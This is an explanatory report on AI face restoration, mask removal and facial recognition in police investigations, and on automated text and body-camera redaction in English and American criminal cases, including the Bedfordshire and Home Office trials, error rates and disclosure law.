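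Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, found that AI restoration made facial recognition less accurate. They used a computer to build line-ups from 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each source picture, the software had to find another picture of the same person among five of the most similar faces in the collection. ArcFace got 89.5 per cent of the line-ups right, and an older system, FaceNet, got 73.0 per cent. The researchers then processed every line-up picture with one AI tool that turns the head to face the camera and another, CodeFormer, that sharpens the face. Accuracy fell to 77.8 per cent for ArcFace and 68.7 per cent for FaceNet.

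FaceNet lost accuracy because processing caused more errors than it corrected. Out of every 1,000 line-ups, the system originally got about 730 right and 270 wrong. Processing corrected about 114 of the 270 wrong results and caused errors in about 157 of the 730 right ones.

In a real case nobody knows which pictures need restoring, so restoring only those requires a prediction. Norman and Farid trained a classifier to make it and report 92.8 per cent accuracy for ArcFace with selective restoration. That is about the score one would get by restoring every failed line-up and no successful one, which requires knowing the results in advance. In the test of the classifier itself, on 48,965 pictures, it flagged 3,470. Restoring those corrected 221 identifications and spoiled 31, a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points.

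The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Dubai pictures were so badly damaged that the software mostly failed on them, so restoration could hardly make the results worse. Norman and Farid's software was already right most of the time, which left more room for restoration to do harm. Their set-up also differs from police practice in an important way, because they altered the line-up and left the source picture alone, whereas a detective would restore the picture from the scene.

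Some users go further and ask AI to draw parts of a face that the camera never saw. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social-media users had the chatbot Grok remove the mask from a picture of the agent. People then identified the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who had nothing to do with the shooting. Cooper and Farid (2026) tested such tools in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*. They had ChatGPT and Gemini draw the hidden part of the face in pictures of 91 US senators wearing medical masks, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits.

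The number of failures depends on how strict the threshold is. A loose threshold finds more true matches but lets more strangers through, which matters a great deal when police search a large database. The table gives Cooper and Farid's results for ArcFace and the number of strangers expected to pass in a search of a million photographs.

| Strangers who pass the threshold | Wrong names from a million photographs | AI-unmasked senators the software missed |
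|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 52.3% |

The software failed to match two ordinary photographs of the same person less than once in 10,000 comparisons, even at the strictest setting. The rates for strangers come from pairs of the same sex and race, so a mixed database would probably produce fewer false matches than the table shows. But the image models may have been trained on photographs of the senators, who are famous, so the results may be worse for less famous people.

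The tools also gave a different face each time. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the similarity to the senator's real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, on a scale where two real photographs of one person averaged 0.71. With that much variation, someone could run the tool repeatedly and select the result they prefer, and Resch tells lawyers to ask about such selection.

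All of these experiments tested software rather than the ability of detectives, witnesses or jurors to match a restored face to a photograph, or a restored number plate to a car, which would bear more directly on a trial. They also used web, press and official pictures. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that existing collections for judging the quality of face pictures lack images from real surveillance cameras and do not account for how restoration affects a face's likeness.

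### Searching with a restored face

In January 2026, a short guidance document, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition*, appeared on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its stated audience is people who run face searches and examine the results. It names no author, so it would be wrong to cite it as NIST's own finding. It relies on standards from two expert groups, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST administers, and the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group.

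The paper's main example is GFP-GAN. In one figure, a search with a CCTV picture returned the subject's own police mugshot, with a low score. After an AI tool enlarged and unblurred the picture, the same search no longer returned the mugshot. According to the paper, the tool had oversharpened the mouth, which changed its shape, and had added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth. This single example gives no error rate, but it fits Norman and Farid's finding that restoration can prevent a match the software would otherwise have made.

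A restored face can also produce what the writers call high-scoring impostors, strangers who resemble the restored picture more than the real person does. They warn that the result depends on the training data and may misrepresent the subject's age or racial features. GFP-GAN does worst on badly damaged pictures and on heads turned far from the camera, partly because the damage its developers simulated differs from the damage real cameras cause. The distorted faces are easy to spot, but a face with no visible flaws can be just as wrong, so the writers want the same precautions for good-looking results.

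They do not forbid searching with a restored picture, and accept that it may sometimes bring the right person onto the list of candidates. But they insist that an examiner deciding whether a candidate is a possible match must compare that person with the original picture, not the AI version.

It is a good rule to compare the candidate with the original image. The software chose the candidate for resembling the restored face, so an examiner who compares those two will find a resemblance but learn nothing new. The original provides a separate check, though it will often be too blurred for anyone to identify the person.

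The rule does not, however, keep the examiner from seeing the restored face before turning to the original, and someone who has just studied a sharp face may well think they see it in the blurred one. A force could prevent this by giving the comparison to a colleague who has seen only the original. Nobody knows how much this matters in practice, because there is no known research on how widely investigators use generative tools with face recognition, according to the document on NIST's site.

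### A lead and proof

A search result can help a detective and still be nearly worthless as proof. In the fourth row of the table, if the culprit is in a database of a million faces, about ten strangers will pass the threshold, and the culprit will pass about 59 per cent of the time. On average, about one name in eighteen on the list is the right one. That helps a detective who can check eighteen alibis, but an arrest based on the list alone would usually be of the wrong person. With a clear, unaltered photograph the odds improve only to about one in eleven, because most of the error comes from the size of the database.

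In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered such an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime.

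The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. He saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. According to the complaint, the department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided what happened.

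ID Tech's account of *Osorio v. Kilmer* mentions no enhancement of the picture, so the ruling is about face matches, but its reasoning should easily extend to restored faces. If a judge needs to know that a name came from a face search, the judge also needs to know that software redrew the face before the search. A warrant application that leaves this out makes a weak lead look much stronger.

The Kentucky League of Cities had already taken a similar position in a policy text (2025), under which face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for an arrest or a search warrant. Ohio's courts have been less clear. In *State v. Tolbert*, a trial judge threw out evidence that police had obtained after a face-recognition match. An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to the ACLU of Ohio's case page,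 *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The civil-liberties group had argued that the detective hid the use of face recognition and told the judge there had been an "identification".

At trial, the prosecution may not need the restored face, because it can rely on evidence the lead turned up, such as phone records or a witness. The jury may never learn that a search took place. But if the witness picked the defendant from a photo line-up, the search may have influenced that choice by selecting someone who resembles the restored picture. The defence therefore needs the original picture, every restored version, the search threshold and the full list of candidates. If the search returned eleven names, the police may have had equal reason to investigate the other ten.

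## Automatic redaction of case papers: the Bedfordshire Police test

Most police forces in England and Wales now use redaction software to remove details from the witness statements, phone downloads and spreadsheets in their case files. In May 2023 Bedfordshire Police compared three of these products. The force picked one that had scored 92 per cent for "accuracy", but did not explain how it had calculated the figure.

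### Why police redact before anyone is charged

In most serious cases, the police investigate and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), a separate body, decides whether to bring charges. Since the end of 2020, the police have had to build a nearly court-ready file before asking for that decision, and to redact any personal data the prosecutor does not need. The *Joint Case Building Inspection Report* (2025), by the police and prosecution inspectorates (HMICFRS and HMCPSI), calls this redaction the "thorniest operational issue" the inspectors met. In the cases that end without a charge, about a fifth of the total, officers have spent hours redacting addresses and birthdays from files that only one prosecutor would see.

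Under the Attorney General's guidelines, officers should first ask whether each document is relevant to the charging decision. If it contains personal data that someone would reasonably expect to stay private, they should then ask whether the prosecutor needs to see it anyway. *Disclosure update*, a commentary on the 2022 edition, calls this the necessity test. The inspectors give the example of a date of birth, which matters if the alleged offence can only be committed against a child but often doesn't otherwise.

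Redacting case papers by hand takes about two minutes a page and 770,000 hours a year, according to NEC Software Solutions, which sells a redaction tool and takes the figures from a review of police productivity. Those figures imply roughly 23 million pages a year. In October 2025 the policing minister told Parliament that police could save over 200,000 hours by not redacting files that go no further than the Crown Prosecution Service (Parallel Parliament, *Crown Prosecution Service*, 2025).

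### How the software finds a name

Suppose a scanned witness statement contains the sentence "I rang Rose Marsh on 07700 900123 when I saw the Golf outside 14 Ash Lane." A typical tool handles it in stages.

The software first turns the image of each page into text, a step called optical character recognition. A poor scan might come out as "R0se Marsh" or "O77OO 9OO123", confusing zeros with the letter O. Every later stage works from this text, so a mistake here can cause them to miss a name.

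Fixed patterns then find details that have a regular format. A British mobile number has eleven digits and starts with 07, so a simple rule finds it unless a zero was scanned as a letter. The same rule will black out an eleven-digit parcel number that starts with 07.

Names follow no fixed pattern, so the tool uses a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model scores each word using the words around it, because "Rose" can also be a flower or a verb, "Marsh" can be wet ground, and "Golf" here is a car. The tool then hides the words that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more names but also hides more ordinary words. A single accuracy figure can't show how the maker has balanced the two.

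An officer then sets rules for what to hide, which might cover phone numbers and addresses but not the suspect's name. The software can recognise a date of birth fairly easily, but somebody has to tell it whether the date matters, which depends on the charge. A name-finder will also miss a description such as "the woman who runs the chip shop by the station", even though it identifies one person.

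Finally, the tool has to delete the redacted text, because a black bar drawn over it may leave the words in the file. This mistake can also happen without AI. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with such bars. Reporters copied the text under the bars and learned that prosecutors had accused him of lying about sharing polling data with an associate whom the FBI linked to Russian intelligence.

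An officer then checks the result, and is much more likely to catch a needless redaction than a missed name. Black bars stand out on the page, but a missed name looks like any other word, so the officer has to read every line to find it, which is the work the tool was bought to save.

### What Bedfordshire tested

Bedfordshire Police describes the test in *Auto-redaction of text for transfer to the Crown Prosecution Service* (2023), published by the College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales. The College publishes such examples without endorsing them. The force compared its existing redaction tool with two newer ones. Each tool processed more than 200 documents, which the force describes as a representative sample, and staff marked the results against a "strict marking criterion" that the account does not set out.

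The winner was Riven DocDefender, which NEC now sells. Besides the 92 per cent, the force reported that false positives (harmless text hidden) were "consistently low" and false negatives (sensitive text missed) were "minimal". It gave no number for either, and no accuracy scores for the two losing products. The counts must have existed, because the force could not have calculated the 92 per cent without them.

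Bedfordshire Police began using DocDefender force-wide in June 2023. The force expected it to save 9,525.60 hours a year.

The force's success stories are more worrying than it seems to realise. A detective redacted a 578-page phone download in 20 minutes, or about two seconds a page, when the job would previously have taken a couple of days. Another finished an 806-page document in around an hour, or four and a half seconds a page. A 300-word page takes over a minute to read at 250 words a minute, so unless somebody else read those documents afterwards, nobody did, even though the force says the product "is not designed to remove the human element".

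A third officer redacted 350,000 spreadsheet cells in half an hour. That speed is less alarming if the officer hid whole columns at once, but the spreadsheet included material covered by public interest immunity, the rule that lets a court withhold information such as an informant's identity. One missed cell in such a file could put a person in danger.

### What 92 per cent could mean

Take a file of 20,000 words, of which 1,000, or 5 per cent, are sensitive. The score has at least four possible meanings.

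| If 92 per cent is the share of | In this file | And yet |
|---|---|---|
| all words treated correctly | 1,600 words are wrong | the tool may have missed all 1,000 sensitive words and hidden 600 harmless ones |
| sensitive words caught (recall) | 80 sensitive words stay visible | it may have hidden thousands of harmless words |
| redactions that were needed (precision) | 8 in every 100 hidden words were harmless | it may have missed most of the sensitive ones |
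| documents with no mistakes | the file as a whole passes or fails | a failed document may have one mistake or hundreds |

On the first meaning, a program that redacted nothing would beat DocDefender. It would score 95 per cent by correctly leaving 19,000 harmless words alone.

Recall is probably closest to what Bedfordshire meant, since the force describes accuracy "in identifying" information that required redaction. If so, the tool missed 8 per cent of that information, which is hard to call "minimal". The force also says that this "precision" cut the risk of accidental disclosure. Precision in the technical sense does not measure that risk, because a tool that correctly hid one phone number and missed everything else would have perfect precision.

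Even a true recall of 92 per cent may not protect a witness, because one missed name can identify them. If the name appears 20 times and the tool has a separate 92 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 81 per cent. In practice, misses are not independent, because a tool that recognises a name will usually catch it everywhere, and a good one can search the whole file for any name it has found once. The remaining misses are more likely to be misspellings, nicknames and bad scans, all common in a phone download.

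Later figures have not settled this. Jacques (2024), in *AI saving thousands of hours of officers' time*, repeated the 92 per cent figure in the trade press. Simpson Associates (2025), which makes a rival tool called RedactXpert, announced that Cleveland Police had cut its redaction process by half, which is a claim about time. Devon & Cornwall Police (2026) had tried the same tool and stopped using it. The force said in January, in reply to a freedom-of-information request for any evaluations of its AI systems, that it held none because it was "still in the trial phase".

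By July Devon & Cornwall Police was testing another product, Secure Redact, with Dorset Police and about 100 officers and staff. It had only limited early results and no estimate of savings across the force, and had not decided whether to adopt the product more widely. It passed on a national forecast that good tools would cut redaction time by 30 to 60 per cent, but that forecast is for audio and video, where the Home Office has run its own trials. Neither Bedfordshire nor Devon & Cornwall cites an independent test.

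Such a test would not be expensive. Two trained people could mark up a few hundred documents separately, settle their disagreements, and compare the tool's output with the agreed version, counting missed and needless redactions for each type of information. Forces may already hold some of the data. DocDefender keeps a log of "key user actions", and if that log includes corrections, it would show which names officers had to redact themselves and which of the tool's redactions they removed. Those counts would understate the errors, because officers overlook some, but they would come from real cases.

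### The two errors harm different people

When redaction misses a name, the person harmed is usually a witness or a victim. In 2023 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reprimanded Thames Valley Police for releasing contextual information that led suspected criminals to a witness's address. The witness moved home. Name-finding software is worst at catching contextual clues, although nothing suggests that software was to blame in this case.

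A needless redaction can harm the defendant. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must give the defence any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case" or of helping the defence. The police must follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect as well as towards them, and must keep what they find. They keep two schedules of relevant material they don't plan to use, one ordinary and one sensitive. The defence normally receives only the ordinary one, as the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains.

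The prosecutor applies the legal test, but often to a copy that the police have already redacted. Suppose one phone record shows a call to a burglary victim an hour before the break-in, and another shows that the caller's number belongs to a man who later sold the stolen goods and has no link to the defendant. If the software hides the number in both records, the prosecutor cannot see that they are connected. The defence sees the same redacted records or, if the prosecutor decides they are unimportant, only a line on the schedule.

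Police could often avoid this by replacing each hidden number with a consistent label, such as "Phone A", so that readers can still see the link. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, such pseudonyms are a form of redaction.

The police always have the full text, and a prosecutor can have it if the charging decision requires it. An officer can also send material unredacted if redacting it would be disproportionate. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, has asked for legal training for the inspectors who approve this. Defence lawyers can ask a judge to order disclosure, but they need some reason to think that useful material exists, and a redacted passage gives them very little basis for thinking so.

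American police do not usually have to redact a file before a prosecutor reads it, so the risk of redaction hiding evidence arises later, when the prosecution passes papers to the defence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, whether they act in good or bad faith. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) the court held them responsible even for favourable evidence known only to the police. A prosecutor therefore could not excuse the redaction of such evidence by blaming the software. However, the defendant has to show a reasonable probability that disclosing the redacted passage would have changed the result, which is harder than meeting the English test for disclosure.

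Redaction can hide evidence that helps the defence even when no software is involved, as it did in the trial of Ted Stevens, a US senator from Alaska. Prosecutors accused him in 2008 of failing to declare gifts, including work on his house by an oil-services company. They gave the defence an FBI interview report with parts blacked out. The full version emerged during the trial and showed that the company's head had said Stevens would have paid if he had received a bill. The judge let the trial continue, and the jury convicted Stevens. In 2009 the judge set the verdict aside after the government admitted to withholding other evidence.

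In February 2026, Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the English criminal courts, recommended that the professional bodies for lawyers write guidance on redaction failures. He was concerned with what defence lawyers should do when they receive material with too little hidden. The government left the matter to those bodies. The review did not ask for guidance on material with too much hidden, an error that a defence lawyer is much less likely to discover.

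### The July 2026 reforms

On 14 July 2026 the Home Office responded to the Leveson review and to an earlier review of disclosure by the barrister Jonathan Fisher. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reports that 35 of Fisher's 45 recommendations were accepted.

The main change is that the official code of practice will make clear that police and prosecutors may use technology to search for material that might help the defence, and that nobody has to read every item. The largest case at the Serious Fraud Office has 48 million documents, and Fisher called it "inconceivable" that officers could review and list the unused material by hand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office proposes AI tooling to accelerate digital disclosure*. He is surely right. Reading 48 million documents at ten seconds each would take one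 person nearly 80 years of full-time work.

The government mostly plans to automate more redaction. It says most forces now have AI tools for redacting text. It rejected Fisher's proposed "data bubble", in which police could send the CPS unredacted files for charging decisions, because this would require amending the Data Protection Act and the Human Rights Act and changing the common law on privacy. Instead, it is looking for ways to cut wasted redaction and testing a narrower list of documents that police must prepare in every case.

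The bubble would probably have done more for fair trials than a better redaction tool, because a prosecutor who saw the whole text could notice a useful line before software hid it. The defence would still have received a redacted copy.

Fisher also wanted an officer in each Crown Court case to certify that any advanced technology used in disclosure had been set up correctly and operated competently. Police and prosecutors objected, and the government prefers assurance at the level of the whole organisation. In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026), a lawyer at the London firm Peters & Peters, criticises this from the defence side. He asks what a defence team can request, and from whom, if it suspects the software missed something. The government has accepted only in principle that the defence should be able to propose search terms for unused material. Eddison-Cook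 also worries that small defence firms lack the money and expertise to challenge the tools.

The government has a point about certificates, since a constable who signs one knows little about how the model works and the signature would add little. But assurance for the whole force doesn't show what happened to one file. A court would learn more from the case log and published error rates for the version of the model in use.

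Eddison-Cook proposes independent technical scrutiny but acknowledges drawbacks to each way of providing it. A statutory regulator could be slow, and its checks could become box-ticking. A single expert appointed jointly by both sides would be costly and might not cope with millions of documents. Private firms might be selling tools to the agencies they were checking.

The Starmer government promised an agreed protocol on testing and record-keeping, and a forum on disclosure technology that would include defence lawyers and judges. It has since left office, so these promises now depend on its successor.

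Redaction is easier to check than searching because the police still hold the original. A lawyer outside the investigation could take a random sample of pages from a disputed file, compare them with the originals, and tell the judge what was redacted, without showing the defence any redacted addresses.

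## Automatic redaction of body-camera video: the Home Office trials

Unlike a name in a witness statement, a face in body-camera video moves, turns away, goes out of focus and passes behind other people, and redaction software has to hide it in every frame. Police in England and Wales take nine hours on average to redact about an hour of footage, and the Home Office expects AI tools to cut that time by up to 60 per cent. Its published accounts of the trials give no figure for how many faces the tools miss.

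### From the camera file to the redacted copy

The software splits the video into frames and runs a detector on each one. The detector is a model trained on pictures in which people drew boxes around faces, number plates or computer screens. Screens are included because a laptop in a patrol car, for example, may show someone's criminal record. The detector draws boxes on each frame and scores them, and the tool keeps those that score above a threshold, as a text redactor does with names.

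The tool then links the boxes from frame to frame into tracks. If it finds a woman's face in frames 100 and 104 but not in the three between, it can fill the gap. Some tools also track backwards, so if the detector first finds her face when she turns to the camera, the tool masks it in the earlier frames too. *EgoEMS* (2025), a research collection of first-person video of emergency medical work, added a stage like this because the face-blurring tool EgoBlur could miss faces in profile or partly hidden.

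Tracking also saves time, because the detector can skip frames. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy system for smart glasses that runs its detector on one frame in six. This made processing six times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

Next, the tool covers each box with a blur, a coarse mosaic or a solid shape. The mask is usually larger than the box, to cover the hair and chin. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) used street footage to test three tools that enlarge the box by 15, 20 and 30 per cent.

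To redact speech, the software makes a transcript with a time for each word, and a person or a model marks the names and addresses to remove. SWGDE's *Video and Audio Redaction Guidelines* recommend covering them with a tone, because a listener could mistake silence for a real pause. They advise against disguising a voice by changing its pitch, because the change may be reversible. If the tone starts a quarter of a second late, the listener may hear the first syllable of a name.

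Finally, the tool exports a new file. SWGDE wants it to keep the original's resolution and frame rate, and wants the practitioner to review the exported file itself. Blurring the picture does not remove hidden data the file may carry, such as GPS positions and the camera's serial number.

### What the Home Office tested

The Home Office examined the market for redaction tools through the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a unit that brings in outside companies. ACE's *Helping police redact sensitive information in media files* (March 2024) describes the early work. Suppliers designed tests and ran them on synthetic data from Surrey Police. Six candidates then redacted some of this data live in front of officials. ACE reported that the results showed "both uses and limits" but gave no detection rates.

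The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) then carried out a wider review, published in October 2025 as *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing*. Staff from 16 forces explained how they redact video, and ACE timed the work. ACE also saw demonstrations of six commercial tools and reviewed the speed and accuracy of each. The published summary reports savings of up to 60 per cent and mentions a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but gives no accuracy figures.

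The 60 per cent time saving is an upper limit, although the summary's opening line omits "up to". The national programme's forecast, which Devon & Cornwall Police passed on, starts at 30 per cent. If an hour of video originally took nine hours to redact, a saving of 30 to 60 per cent would leave between 3.6 and 6.3 hours of work. Some of that time presumably goes on checking the software's output. Checking less would save more time, so the saving is hard to judge without an error rate.

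The rollout has gone ahead anyway. BlueLight Commercial's *Audio Visual Multi Media (AVMM) Redaction* (2024) asked suppliers for information on behalf of police forces. Katz (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, wrote in a February letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*, that forces were beginning to adopt AI redaction for CCTV and body-worn video, and that funding for a new national centre would ensure that tools were "rigorously tested before operational use".

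That centre, PoliceAI, opened in June with £75 million over three years. According to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, audio-visual redaction will free up a million hours a year if all 43 forces use it. If the estimate assumes a 60 per cent saving on the nine hours it takes to redact an hour of footage, forces must be redacting about 185,000 hours of footage a year. The government promised independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias, and a public registry of police AI tools, with a first version due by the autumn. Error rates for the redaction tools would have been most useful before forces began choosing between them.

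In the United States, much of the demand for redaction comes from public-records requests. Almost 80 per cent of large police agencies use body cameras regularly, according to the R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*. A single request may require an agency to hide victims and witnesses throughout a long recording. The California Highway Patrol, which has nearly 11,000 staff, signed a contract for Veritone Redact in 2026. *CHP to Accelerate Evidence Redaction & Public Records Fulfillment Through Veritone Redact* (2026), a company press release published by Police Magazine, says the tool will significantly speed up this work. The patrol must also redact footage for court support and the media.

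Vendors sometimes publish accuracy figures. Secure Redact's *Automated audio and video redaction* advertises "over 99% accuracy" for the product on trial in Devon and Cornwall. As with Bedfordshire's 92 per cent, buyers need to ask what the figure measures.

### How often detectors miss a face

The test closest to police work is small and old. *Towards On-Device Face Recognition in Body-worn Cameras* (2021) cites an experiment on 638 face images from a body-worn camera, in which the best of three detectors reached 94 per cent accuracy. Later tests are larger, but they use other wearable cameras or cameras mounted on vehicles.

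One of the most informative tests comes from robotics. For *RoboCap-10k* (2026), workers in eleven countries wore cameras on their hats during ordinary shifts, and the researchers had to hide the faces of colleagues and customers. Most face detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level, so the team trained its own on about 1,000 hours of hat-camera footage. It then compared this detector with RetinaFace, a standard face detector, on 1,336 faces from recordings not used in training.

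The table gives recall at two settings, a stricter one that allows one false alarm every twenty frames and a looser one that allows one every five. The last row shows how many needless blurs each setting would add to ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

| | Own detector, loose setting | Own detector, strict setting | RetinaFace, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 87.7% | 77.3% | 25.1% |
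| Small faces (24 to 32 pixels) | 69.8% | 51.1% | 1.4% |
| Faces near the edge of the picture | 85.1% | 71.2% | 15.8% |
| Needless blurs in ten minutes | 3,600 | 900 | 900 |

The team chose the strict setting for its own detector, although that setting misses more faces, because needless blurs often cover the worker's hands or the object in them. These blurs matter in court for the same reason, since a trial may depend on what someone was holding. The recall figures are for the detector alone. Tracking covers some of the missed faces, but the researchers do not report how many.

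Camera movement makes people harder to detect. Umair and colleagues tested their smart-glasses system, which hides whole bodies, on 16,507 frames. It found 97.6 per cent of the people it was meant to find, but only 88.3 per cent when the wearer's head moved quickly. It found 87.4 per cent of everyone visible, including small figures in the background. A police camera moves most during a chase or a struggle, which is often the part that matters at trial.

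Results also depend heavily on the footage and the settings. EgoBlur found 97.4 per cent of faces in the smart-glasses test, but Buettner and colleagues found that it protected only 42.7 per cent on street footage at its default setting. Lowering its threshold raised that to 59.9 per cent but increased needless blurs in 300 frames from 3 to 148. Another free tool, deface, protected 96.6 per cent and added 414 needless blurs, more than one per frame. The researchers' own system protected the most faces, 97.1 per cent, with 149 needless blurs, although they had tuned it on the same recordings. It takes about three seconds a frame on a powerful graphics card, or 15 hours for a ten-minute video.

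A single setting can make software miss many faces, and a test that scores only the images in which the software found a face will not count them. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) ran a commercial system used in forensic work on artificial faces in passport-style photographs, CCTV stills and simulated video, some of it in the style of a body-worn camera. The system found no face in 22 per cent of the images. After Geradts lowered the minimum distance between the eyes that the system would accept, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent.

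### Light and skin tone

Face detectors make more errors in poor light, and some evidence suggests they also make more on darker skin. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, sent more than five million artificially degraded images to face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They counted an error whenever the detector found a different number of faces in the degraded image than in the original. In one set of images, errors were about 60 per cent more likely for people in dim light, and about 25 per cent more likely for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Current services may well do better.

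A later study, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), looked at how well a model detects whole people. In good natural light, the model detected lighter-skinned people better than darker-skinned people. In dim natural light, it did about equally well with both groups. The study did not test face detection, and a redaction tool that finds a person can still miss the face.

Some apparent differences between groups may come from the photographs. *FairDeFace* (2025) compared five detectors on several collections of faces. RetinaFace found almost every face in most of them but only 28 per cent in BFW, a collection balanced by race and sex. Another detector found nearly all the faces in BFW. Geradts notes that BFW's pictures are small crops, which probably explains RetinaFace's low score better than the race of the people in them. Testers would need police footage of different groups, filmed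 at similar distances and in similar light, to find out whether a redaction tool exposes darker-skinned bystanders more often.

### Counting people instead of frames

Suppose a witness's face is in view throughout a ten-minute video of 18,000 frames. If the tool misses the face in 0.1 per cent of them, it is left uncovered in 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds in total. If a vendor's figure of 99 per cent means that the tool misses one frame in a hundred, the face is uncovered in 180 frames, or six seconds, and anyone with the file can pause it on the clearest one.

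Missed frames tend to come in runs. At the strict setting, the *RoboCap-10k* detector missed 22.7 per cent of faces. If misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss the same face five frames running only about once in 1,700 attempts, and tracking would hide nearly every face. But a face that is too small or too close to the edge in one frame is usually still so in the next, and tracking can't help if the detector never finds the face.

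An average over frames can conceal that a tool missed some people entirely. Suppose the same video shows a suspect in all 18,000 frames and nine passers-by for two seconds each, which makes 18,540 appearances of a face. A tool that hides the suspect in every frame but misses all nine passers-by has a recall of 97.1 per cent, although it protected only one person out of ten.

A useful test would therefore list everyone who appears in a sample of footage and count each person as exposed if any frame shows them clearly enough to identify. It would also need to define "clearly enough". Buettner and colleagues leave faces smaller than eight pixels square uncovered, partly because people do no better than chance at recognising strangers' faces at slightly larger sizes. They warn that this does not guarantee anonymity against software or acquaintances, and the person a witness fears most may be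 an acquaintance.

Even a tool that hides every face may not conceal people's identities. Umair and colleagues trained software to recognise people by their walk, using only the positions of their joints, and it picked the right person out of 50 about 90 per cent of the time. People can also be identified by their clothes, a tattoo or the front door behind them, which a face detector does not detect.

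Human reviewers catch many of the mistakes, but checking takes time. For *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of first-person video, Carnegie Mellon University ran 500 hours of footage through commercial redaction software, and people then spent 780 hours checking it. They removed needless blurs from 115 hours of the video and added missing ones to 35 hours of it. Each full review took about half the video's running time, and at double speed an 18-frame exposure lasts three-tenths of a second.

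### Why a blur can leak

A blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, and a mosaic replaces each block of pixels with a single value. Both results still depend on what lay underneath, so different faces leave different traces. Traces that are useless to a person may still allow software to choose between a few candidates. Video adds to the risk because each frame samples the same face or number plate slightly differently, and software can combine the samples. A solid shape is the same whatever it covers, and reveals only the size, position and movement of the thing behind it.

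Buettner and colleagues tested how well light blurring hides faces by having face-recognition software match blurred faces to the unblurred originals. The software chose correctly in about half of the attempts on one set of footage and 57 per cent on another. Finding the original frame is easier than finding a different photograph of the same person, so the test favoured the software. The researchers' own system blurs faces more heavily and fills number plates with solid white so that nobody can recover them by combining frames.

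*RoboCap-10k* calls its blur irreversible because the video is re-encoded and the originals are not released. But re-encoding does not remove information that is still in the blur. SWGDE warns that a heavy blur may stop people from identifying the subject while software still can, and cites research in which an extreme mosaic stopped both. It strongly recommends a filter that nobody can reverse after export. A solid shape is the safer choice for a witness in danger.

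### The redacted copy in court

The officer who wore the camera can authenticate a redacted video as fairly showing the event apart from the masks and tones, but often can't explain the edits. Whoever explains them needs to identify the original, say what the tool hid and on whose instructions, and confirm that they compared the whole exported copy with the original and found no other changes. Software can help by subtracting one video from the other, frame by frame, which should leave only small differences from compression outside the masks.

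Redaction can hide evidence as well as identities. If a court must decide whether a man reached for his waistband, a mask on a bystander standing in front of him might cover his hand at that moment. A mask also removes an expression or a glance that might show whether someone was afraid, and a tone over an address may drown out an officer's warning. With 900 needless blurs in ten minutes, some could easily cover something relevant to the case. Jurors may also assume that a person was masked because they are frightened of the defendant.

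If the other side objects that an edited recording is incomplete, Rule 106 entitles it only to the parts of a statement that fairness requires. Since December 2023, the rule has allowed those parts in even if they would otherwise be hearsay. This especially helps defendants, because the hearsay rules normally stop them from offering their own earlier words as proof.

Federal appeals courts have reached different results when applying the rule to edited recordings and confessions. In *United States v. Sutton* (1986), prosecutors had used parts of a taped conversation. The court held that the trial judge should have let a defendant introduce other parts that put them in context, but it found the error harmless. In *United States v. Vallejos* (2014), a defendant wanted jurors to have his whole confession, partly so that they would see him as a human being. The court allowed the edited version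 because it was not misleading.

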